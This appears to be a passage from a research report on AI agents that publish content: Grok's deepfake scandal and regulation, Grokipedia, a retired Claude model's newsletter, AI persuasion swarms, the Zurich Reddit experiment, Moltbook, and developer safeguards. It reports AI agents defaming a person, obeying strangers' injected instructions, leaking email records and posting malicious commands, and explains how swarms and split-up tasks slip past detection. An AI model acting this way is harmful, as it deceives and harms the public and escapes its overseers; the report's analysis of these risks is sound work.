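Ofcom is examining whether X took steps to prevent illegal content, removed it quickly and assessed the risk of it before changing its service. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In an October update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied. It had not issued a provisional view, and if it does, X can respond before any final decision. Ofcom has dropped its line of inquiry into X's age checks for pornography because X made changes after Ofcom found a gap.

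Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the separate Grok app, because British law only partly covers chatbots. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the law treats an AI-made image shared on a social network like any other post. Publishing an image on X therefore brought it under Ofcom's powers, even though making the same image privately in the app might not have.

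In January the European Commission opened an investigation into how X assessed and limited the risks of Grok, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December. EU law requires the largest platforms to report each year on the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The platforms write these assessments themselves, so even a binding law can depend on a company's judgement about which of its products to include. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave out a service built into it.

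The Commission fined X €120 million under the same law in late 2025, but not over the images. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the fine was partly for misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging it in court, with the support of the US government. X was one of only three companies fined under that law by December 2026, according to *Soziale Medien* from the German news site inSüdthüringen. The images did lead to new legislation. An EU ban on AI tools that make such pictures of identifiable people without their consent took effect in December 2026, Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports.

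France has gone furthest in criminal law. Its investigation of X also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and how the platform promotes content. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

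The US states of Oregon and Virginia filed separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026) describes them as consumer-protection cases, so the company's public promises are central, and the states say it misled people about Grok's safety. Their complaints also allege that the team testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, and that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation initially contained enough information for the authorities to act on. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* reports these claims and the company's reply that it has zero tolerance for child exploitation and now uses automated classifiers to screen both requests and results.

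The US Justice Department has taken a different view from the two states. In August it argued that the users who requested the images were to blame, not the company that made the tool, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. The users plainly share the blame, but they needed Grok to post through its account, and xAI decided which requests Grok would carry out.

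### Grokipedia

Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared all of it with the English Wikipedia. Much of Grokipedia was adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. The Grokipedia articles that carry that licence are on average 90% similar to the originals.

The two differ more in how they handle mistakes. Wikipedia readers can correct an error themselves, and other readers can reverse the change, while Grokipedia's registered users can only propose an edit. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) describes how a language model then accepts or rejects the proposal and writes an explanation. Someone with a false entry under their name therefore has to get a correction approved by software the publisher runs. This could be faster than waiting for a volunteer, and less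 tiring than arguing with a stubborn editor. But the model that reviews edits may well miss the same errors as the model that writes the entries, and whoever sets the reviewing model's instructions decides which sources it should treat as reliable.

Researchers have mostly measured Grokipedia's sources. *What did Elon change?* used reliability ratings from Wikipedia's editors and from earlier research, and found that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia but draws a smaller share of them from reliable sites and a larger share from unreliable ones. It cites the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cites neither. These citations suggest that nothing in the process reliably excludes such sources, though they are a trivial fraction of the total and some could support articles about the sites themselves. A critic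 could object that ratings by Wikipedia's editors are bound to favour Wikipedia.

The studies disagree about whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on academic sources. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia does. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the reverse in 1,000 pairs of heavily revised articles, and again in 200 pairs on core topics collected in September 2026. In the second set, Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 88% of the pairs. The choice of articles probably explains much of the disagreement, because *What did Elon change?* covered everything, including hundreds of thousands of minor entries, while *Epistemic Substitution* looked at subjects that many people had already worked on. *Epistemic Substitution* also found that Grokipedia had fewer citations per thousand words, but its articles were much longer, so it could still have more citations overall.

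Researchers have studied political slant less. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons, of 6 and 395 article pairs. Both found mostly left-leaning framing in the two encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The paper also notes that the articles differ most on political and controversial subjects, which may indicate where xAI focused. All the earlier studies examined version 0.1 of Grokipedia, and version 0.2 is much less wordy, so their results may already be out of date.

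None of these measurements shows how often Grokipedia is wrong, because an article can cite a poor source for a true statement or misrepresent a good source. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to check a sample of individual claims, as they have done for other encyclopedias.

### The Claude Opus 3 newsletter

Before retiring Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, Anthropic interviewed the model about its preferences. The model's answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic suggested a blog. This became Claude's Corner, a Substack newsletter that the company planned to run weekly for at least three months.

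Only Anthropic's staff can veto an essay, and the company has not said what would meet its high bar for a veto, as The Verge's *Anthropic gives its retired Claude AI a Substack* notes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a false claim about a living person would be enough. The rule is no more binding than xAI's promise to review prompt changes, and Anthropic could drop it at any time.

The staff's review has had little to prevent, however. Anthropic expected reflections on AI safety, philosophical musings and occasional poetry. Members of the public cannot request an essay about a neighbour, and a weekly schedule produces about 13 essays in three months, which one employee could read in an afternoon. Anthropic also states that the model does not speak for the company. The worst likely outcome is a silly or embarrassing essay. Claude's Corner is also not strictly a publishing agent, because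 staff review the essays.

### What separated the bad outcomes from the harmless one?

The most obvious difference is that someone reviewed the essays before publication. Nobody reviewed Tay's tweets or Grok's posts first, and there were too many for anyone to do so. A reviewer would have needed no special training to stop a post praising Hitler or a picture of an undressed child. But people use Grok on X because it answers immediately, so reviewing every post first would have defeated the product's purpose.

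Strangers also had much more influence over the bad cases. They chose what Tay repeated and which people Grok undressed in images. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in May 2025 Grok answered harmless questions about baseball with posts about "white genocide" as a result of an employee's instruction. A developer that closes its bot to strangers still has to guard against problems caused by its own staff and old code.

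The risk of harm also depended on the subject matter. Essays about a model's experience are unlikely to hurt anyone, while a feature for altering photographs of people can hurt someone with each use. Grokipedia falls between the two because it has a huge number of unreviewed articles, some about living people, but strangers can't dictate an entry. Studies so far have found weak sourcing and a modest slant. Errors in a little-read entry could go unnoticed for years, so the absence of a scandal is only mildly reassuring.

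Owning both the model and the platform let a developer stop publication quickly, but didn't guarantee that it would. xAI controlled both and still left the image feature partly open for more than two weeks, while Microsoft, which didn't own Twitter, withdrew Tay in two days.

These are a handful of episodes at three companies, and the newsletter differs from the others in having reviewers, a dull subject and a slow schedule, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its good record. If the staff never had reason to stop an essay, their review contributed nothing. The sample is also skewed, because reporters are more likely to write about a bot that praises Hitler than a company account that posts the weather for years without trouble. A more informative test would compare the same model on the same subject with and without a reviewer, but no developer has published one.

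## What could many publishing agents do to public debate?

Tay, Grok and MJ Rathbun each published under one name, so readers could tell how much of the material came from a single source. They can't tell when one operator runs a thousand accounts under different names. A swarm is a group of agents or AI-run accounts that act together, and the main worry is that readers will mistake one operator's opinion for the opinion of many people. Researchers disagree about how much this would change public debate. Machine-written text is cheap to produce and, in experiments, persuasive, but most online posts have hardly any readers.

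### How a swarm would work

The policy paper *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

Suppose someone who wants a city to drop its plans for a tram line sets up agents as a retired nurse, a taxi driver, a student and several hundred other residents, each with a file of notes on what the character has said. For a few weeks they post about football and the weather in local groups. Then the nurse's account objects that the works would delay ambulances, the taxi driver's complains about lost parking, and the student's asks for cheaper buses instead. The accounts like one another's posts. The software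 tracks which arguments get the most replies and, when ambulances come out ahead, has more of the characters mention them. A resident who reads three of the groups sees what look like people with nothing in common reaching the same conclusion.

Agreement like this adds evidence only if the people who agree are independent. Suppose a reader thinks the tram is as likely as not to go over budget, and that residents' predictions about this are right 60% of the time. One prediction of an overrun should move the reader from 50% to 60%. Ten independent predictions should move the reader to about 98%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one operator wrote all ten, they are worth no more than one, and the reader should stay at 60%. People don't do this calculation as they read, but Schroeder and colleagues argue that they revise their opinions to match their peers more than to match the evidence.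 If so, readers would commonly make the mistake of treating the ten predictions as independent.

Older networks of automated accounts were easier to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. Platforms look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, and a model that writes each post from scratch in a different voice removes much of that similarity. Schroeder and colleagues expect coordination to leave some statistical trace, but accept that the trace will be hard to tell from that of a genuine campaign, in which many people start saying the same thing at once.

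A swarm could also attack one person, as MJ Rathbun did Scott Shambaugh, but with thousands of apparent critics. Shambaugh could point to one agent and one article, but a journalist who received a thousand differently worded complaints would struggle to show that they had a single author, and might give up public work before anyone established it. People who know about swarms could also dismiss real critics they dislike as bots. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that some operators would welcome exposure, because it spreads distrust as effectively as a successful deception does.

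The paper presents all these harms as conditional. The political uses of AI it cites as already happening are simpler, such as fabricated news outlets and deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. So the case for worrying about swarms rests on evidence about their parts, starting with the price.

### What a swarm would cost

Commercial models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If 1,000 accounts each post 20 items a day at 150 tokens an item, they produce 3 million tokens a day. That costs $30 at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, or $150 at $50 per million. If each post took a person three minutes, an operator without a model would need 125 people working eight-hour days to produce the same 20,000 posts.

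The $30 pays only for writing. To answer in character, a model must also read the character's notes and the conversation it is joining. If that comes to 3,000 tokens per post, the swarm reads 60 million tokens a day, which costs $120 at an assumed $2 per million, four times as much as the writing. An operator could save this money by posting without reading, but the swarm would then ignore what people say to it, as the older kind of network does.

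An operator running 1,000 accounts may well spend more on the accounts than on the text they post. A platform can ask for a phone number, limit how often a new account posts, and remove accounts it judges to be fake. If it removed 5% of the operator's accounts each day, the operator would have to replace 50 a day, and each replacement would start without followers or a history. The operator would also have to hide that all the accounts connect from the same place.

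This division of costs matters for self-regulation because a model's developer controls only the cheap part. If the developer closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to another model for about the same $30. The platform controls the expensive part, but Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will use this power voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that attract advertising money. But a platform that drives away its real users has no business left, so it has some reason to keep swarms at a level users will tolerate.

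### How persuasive are models in experiments?

The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments with 76,977 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

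The conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained about two-fifths of the effect.

A blog or social media post is more like a single message than a conversation, and the researchers also had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. That is still a large effect for 200 words, though the participants were paid to read them.

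Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This gives less reason to expect, as Schroeder and colleagues do, that much of a swarm's power will come from fitting messages to each community. But the experiments tailored arguments to individuals, and a message in a community's own slang may work differently.

Cheaper models can also be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Because the small model's weights are public, no developer could cut off an operator who used this set-up.

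Information, or text that looked like it, persuaded people best. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, while models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than that second group. But the instruction to supply facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions overall, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

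The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model pressed for 25 claims in one short conversation runs out of well-supported ones. If so, an operator who asks only for persuasive posts can expect many false ones.

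### Can models beat professional persuaders?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments that compared newer models with people who had a record of changing minds. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion on British policy questions, relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

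| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried to help the debaters do well. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points.

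The AI also did better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI. Donating pennies from a bonus is a low-stakes decision, but it is still an action.

Most of the AI's advantage appears to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A 150-token post is about 110 words, so one post by an agent is probably no more persuasive than one by a capable person. Many agents could in principle make up the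 volume by spreading thirty claims across thirty accounts, but the experiments did not test that.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the other party had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models. For now, that largely means relying on the rules developers and operators set for themselves.

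These results need some caution because the 2025 and 2026 teams overlap. Both include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Christopher Summerfield co-wrote both papers and the paper on swarms. The teams registered their experiments in advance and published data, but replication by an unconnected group would make the findings much firmer.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they used dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts made more than a thousand comments. Their invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor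 and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Users of the forum mark comments that have changed their view. By this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to a draft of the findings that iAfrica describes. The figure deserves little weight because the researchers never published the draft, and the comparison seems to be with ordinary users, some of whom may have written only a single line. The models could also generate whatever life story suited the argument, an advantage honest commenters don't have. The draft's statement that nobody on the forum suggested that AI might have written the comments is more worrying.

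In the experiment, members of the team read each comment before posting it, to ensure that "no harmful or unethical content was published", but they still let the AI pose as an assault survivor. They presumably saw the deception as part of the method.

The safeguards around the team were also largely voluntary. The university's ethics committee warned that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions are not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The instructions to the models included a false assurance that the users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, too late to prevent any effect the comments had. When they complained, the university stood by its approval but said the lead researcher had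 received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the team decided not to publish its results.

### From a paid conversation to a crowded feed

People scrolling through a feed have hundreds of things to read and no reason to finish any of them, unlike participants in a paid study, who have one text and a reason to read it. Sceptics argue that reach and attention limit an influence campaign more than the quality of its text does, and the persuasion researchers accept much of this. In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The 2026 paper adds that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive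 it is.

The best-known precedent supports the sceptics. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran a large campaign on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the operation relied on human labour, which limited its pace and its ability to experiment, and that it also aimed to sow distrust. Cheaper labour would have let the agency post more but would not by itself have given the posts more readers, although constant testing might have shown the agency which posts spread.

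Most of the effect also fades with time. In September 2026, the researchers again asked participants in the first three of the later experiments for their opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

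A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. If an AI campaign in a city of a million adults gets 5,000 people to hold a full conversation about the tram, and each shifts by 12.9 points, average opinion across the city moves by about 0.06 points that day. If the shift shrinks to 1.9 points each by the following year, the average is only about 0.01 points from where it started. To make a visible difference, the campaign would need to reach a much larger part of the city, or the same people many times. The experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

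There are still reasons to take the risk seriously. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text with voters, which solves part of the problem of reach. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general chatbots every week, some of them about politics. And a false consensus can work without anyone following an argument, because people can see in a second that everyone in the group seems to oppose the tram. Neither set of experiments measured that effect, because each participant dealt with one persuader at a time.

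Reach is also a much smaller obstacle when the audience is small. A few hundred invented residents would go unnoticed in a national election, but they could dominate a neighbourhood group or a council's public consultation, or fill one journalist's inbox. The sceptics are probably right about national opinion in the near term, but their argument applies less to local questions, such as a council's decision about a tram.

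### What Moltbook shows

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the closest thing to a field test of mass publishing by agents. It opened on 28 January 2026, and MJ Rathbun visited it early on. *When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company 10a Labs, examined 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days. It used a language model to sort the posts and classed 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

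Manipulative posts, the vaguest category, account for 12.88 of the 18.28 percentage points. The category includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility to humans in general. The researchers warn that it may be too broad, and their human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about these posts. Toxic posts account for another 3.7 points. The 3,378 malicious posts, which account for 1.48 points, are the best established because a security specialist reviewed them. They include scams, attempts to steal passwords and commands that would give a stranger control of another agent's computer. The researchers had no matching sample from a human forum, so they could not tell whether agents behave worse than people do.

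A single person may also be responsible for many of the harmful posts. Two accounts with nearly the same name, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in one minute. If the model flagged all of them, they make up about 17% of the harmful posts. The accounts repeated the same few lines, like older copy-and-paste networks and very unlike the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe.

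In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out from the timing of posts how much of Moltbook agents produced by themselves. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will make them less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores about 1.3, although both average four hours. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

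Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The 54.8% figure appears to be the Tsinghua University estimate that Shambaugh cited as the share of activity from people posing as bots. But Li classified accounts, not activity, and a person who tells an agent to post something is not necessarily posing as a bot.

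Li was able to check the method because a security failure took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, after which every operator had to log their agents in again by hand. Accounts with attentive owners should have come back first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent support for the method, but irregular timing can have other causes, such as a faulty computer or a script that posts in bursts. Li also found no relationship between an account's timing and whether its posts looked promotional or made to order. The 54.8% is best read as a rough sign that people were heavily involved.

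Li also traced six of the stories that made Moltbook famous, including those about the agents' supposed consciousness, their invented religion and their hostility to humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Insofar as Moltbook affected human debate, it did so mainly through screenshots of dramatic posts, many of which people probably helped create.

Other measurements make the site look tamer. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, analysed about 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that two-thirds were neutral in tone, with anger the leading emotion in only 63. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew more warnings in reply than other posts did. They took this as a sign that agents restrain one another. Their method only counts keywords, though, and assumes that agents wrote everything,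 which Li's results make doubtful. (They put the share of posts with instructions at 18.4%, which has nothing to do with the similar figure for harmful posts.)

Moltbook is weak evidence on whether agents can persuade people, since its agents mostly addressed each other and rarely at any length. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Moltbook is better evidence of what happens when a platform has almost no rules. The site set no limit on how often an account could post, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share of activity fell to 0.5%. Fairly basic enforcement therefore worked against crude flooding. It is less clear whether it would work against a thousand accounts that each post 20 differently worded items a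 day.

### When other models read the posts

A post that no human reads can still reach people through another model. Moltbook, for example, is open to search engines and to anyone who collects text for training. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, counted 1,084,831 Moltbook posts in an archive they exported on 9 April.

Search is the faster route. A chatbot that looks something up takes in the pages it finds as part of its input, so a false post can affect an answer as soon as a search engine lists it. If the chatbot reads five pages and an agent wrote one of them, that page is a fifth of its evidence. Thousands of other pages could fill those five places when the topic is a national controversy, but there may be only a handful about a private person. Shambaugh's fear that a recruiter's chatbot might repeat the article about him is therefore reasonable.

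The slower route is training. Developers gather huge amounts of text from the web, filter it and train new models on what is left, so a false claim that gets past the filters can become part of a model's general knowledge. Schroeder and colleagues call deliberate attempts to cause this "LLM grooming". Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects training data. The inference is plausible, but it concerns the operators' intent and doesn't establish that any model absorbed their claims.

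To measure how training on agents' posts affects a model, Brach and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on the Moltbook posts at three strengths. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Its score fell from 36.6% to between 23.1% and 18.7%, with the lowest score after the heaviest training. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that machine-written text damages models trained on it.

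But the researchers also trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit, most of it presumably written by people, and its score fell to about 21% at all three training strengths. After the lightest training, the Reddit version did worse than the Moltbook one. The damage therefore seems to come from training on casual forum posts in general, whether people or AI systems wrote them.

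Brach and colleagues also trained the model only on forum posts in this extra round, while a developer would mix them into a much larger collection. The Moltbook posts contain about 23 million words, or some 31 million tokens. Hackenburg and colleagues list Llama 3's training data as 15 trillion tokens, so the posts would have made up roughly one part in 480,000. On most subjects such a small share would probably make no difference. But there is much less other text about an obscure person or a local dispute, so a false claim about one could have more effect, and a general test of misconceptions would not detect it.

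## How well do developers' own technical limits work?

Developers have seven main technical ways to limit a publishing agent. They can train the model to refuse some requests, give it standing instructions in a system prompt, screen what it writes, monitor customers' accounts, cap how much an account can produce, require a person's approval, and mark the output as machine-made. Each prevents some harm, but someone can switch each one off, and most don't check whether a post is true.

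### Refusals and system prompts

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them in many examples. This makes the model much more likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples, but it doesn't block forbidden text outright. An operator who rents the model cannot undo the training, so for most operators refusal training is the hardest limit to remove.

Whether the model refuses depends on the text it receives. A request to write that a named shop sells recalled brakes looks the same whether the claim is true or false. A harmful task can also consist of individually harmless steps, such as looking up a person's career, summarising it and drafting a critical article. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give a parallel from banking. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that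 someone is splitting a payment to stay below a reporting threshold. A check that considers each transfer separately will pass all five.

The system prompt is easier to change, since anyone who can edit the file can remove a rule. The model also receives it alongside web pages, emails and comments from strangers, so it can treat a stranger's message as an instruction. In a two-week live test that Marín and Chaudhary summarise, agents disclosed 124 email records in response to unauthorised requests and accepted false identities.

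An agent's behaviour can also drift while its instructions stay the same. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' success at their tasks fell by 42%, with the decline typically starting after about 73 interactions. This is weak evidence about real blogs because it comes from a simulation and measures success at tasks, not harm. But it's a reason to doubt the sample order in OpenClaw's documentation, which ends the owner's review of posts after 30 days, since a month of good drafts may be a poor guide to the quality of later posts.

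Marín and Chaudhary propose software that compares an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour and can tighten the agent's limits but not relax them. They have not yet tested it empirically.

### Output classifiers and the effect of volume

An output classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores each item for signs of harm and blocks or flags those above a threshold. The developer runs it and can turn it off, but an operator who rents the model usually can't. Classifiers are well suited to detecting slurs, threats and sexual images, which are recognisable from the item alone. A false accusation in a polite paragraph is much harder to detect, because the classifier would need facts that are not in the text.

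Even a very low error rate can cause harm when an AI system publishes many items. If each item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, independent of the others, an agent that publishes 10,000 items has about a 63% chance of publishing at least one harmful one. The chance that all 10,000 are harmless is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

At the same error rate, the bicycle shop's weekly blog would have only about a 0.5% chance of publishing a harmful post in a year, and its owner could reasonably decide not to worry. But if 10,000 shops made the same decision, they would publish about 52 harmful posts a year, so a risk that is small for each operator can still be large for the public.

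A good filter helps, but it creates a second problem. Suppose a service handles a million items a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The daily results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The classifier produces about 10,100 flags a day, and fewer than 1% of them are correct. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or 42 people working eight hours each. If the service blocks every flagged post without checking, it suppresses almost 10,000 harmless posts a day.

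Raising the threshold reduces reviewers' work but lets more harm through. If the higher threshold flags only 0.1% of harmless items and still catches 80% of harmful ones, reviewers get about 1,080 flags, which take 36 hours to check. The number of harmful items that escape rises from 5 a day to 20. Whether the reduced work justifies that increase depends on how bad the items are, so a developer might accept it for rude jokes but not for images of undressed children. Under self-regulation alone, the developer makes that choice, and the people whom the posts name or depict have no say.

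### Account monitoring and rate limits

A classifier assesses one item, while account monitoring looks for patterns across everything a customer does. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy, describes what the large developers kept for this purpose in late 2025. Anthropic could retain inputs and outputs for up to two years if its classifiers flagged a prompt, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. OpenAI's abuse detection triggered retention for at least 30 days, with no fixed upper limit. The criteria for a flag were opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether a run of hostile posts about a private person would have triggered one.

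Some business customers have agreements under which the developer retains nothing. This makes sense for a hospital or a law firm, but if one of their agents later publishes something false, the developer will have few records to review. Mireshghallah and Li object to long retention because stored conversations can leak or end up in court. This is a good objection, and it means a developer can't strengthen this limit by retaining more without exposing customers who have done nothing wrong to those risks.

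Monitoring also covers only the developer's own service. The developer has the text its model produced, but often can't tell whether the customer published it, deleted it or used it in a novel.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make, or how many posts a platform will accept from it, in a given time. It doesn't depend on content, so it works equally well on true and false posts, in any language. On Moltbook, a cap of one post a minute for each account would have cut the two spam accounts' burst of 4,999 posts to two.

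If one in 10,000 of an agent's posts is harmful, a cap of ten posts a day lowers the chance of at least one harmful post in a year to about 31%. The cap also gives the operator time to notice smaller mistakes before a serious one. But developers usually sell higher limits to customers who want them, and a rate limit doesn't stop an agent from doing damage with a single article, as MJ Rathbun did.

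### Do human approvers pay attention?

An approval gate brings in a person who may know things the software doesn't. The operator chooses whether to have one and can remove it at any time. Its value depends on whether the approver really reads the drafts, and people are bad at long, repetitive checking. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within about half an hour they began to miss more of them. Later visual search experiments found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Security researchers have found that people who see the same warning many times learn to dismiss it without reading it.

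In the example above, only about one flag in 106 is correct, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on each would go about three and a half hours between harmful items. If tired reviewers missed 30% of those items, the system would stop about 67 of the day's 100 harmful items instead of 95. The 30% is an assumption, and the real miss rate could be much lower because reading drafts is more varied than watching a clock. A shop owner who reads one draft a week about her own trade is much better placed to catch problems than a moderator who has to clear 240 flags in a day.

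Even experts who take their time can miss AI-generated content. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, three researchers with long experience of AI-generated content examined 500 social media posts for signs of it. At least two of them judged each post, and they discussed their disagreements. Five posts that they had classed as unclear or as showing no signs of AI turned out to carry a platform's AI label, though the researchers had spent significant time on each.

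An approval step also enforces only the approver's standards, so an attentive approver with poor judgement may do no better than an inattentive one. The Zurich researchers, for example, approved comments written in the voice of an invented assault survivor.

Operators could test their own approval gates by slipping a few drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the approver stops. An approver who passes all of them delays publication but does little to catch errors.

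### How a text watermark works

Unlike the limits described so far, which are meant to stop harmful posts, provenance marking is meant to show afterwards that a machine made a post. This can help readers judge the post and help platforms find others from the same source. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method for text.

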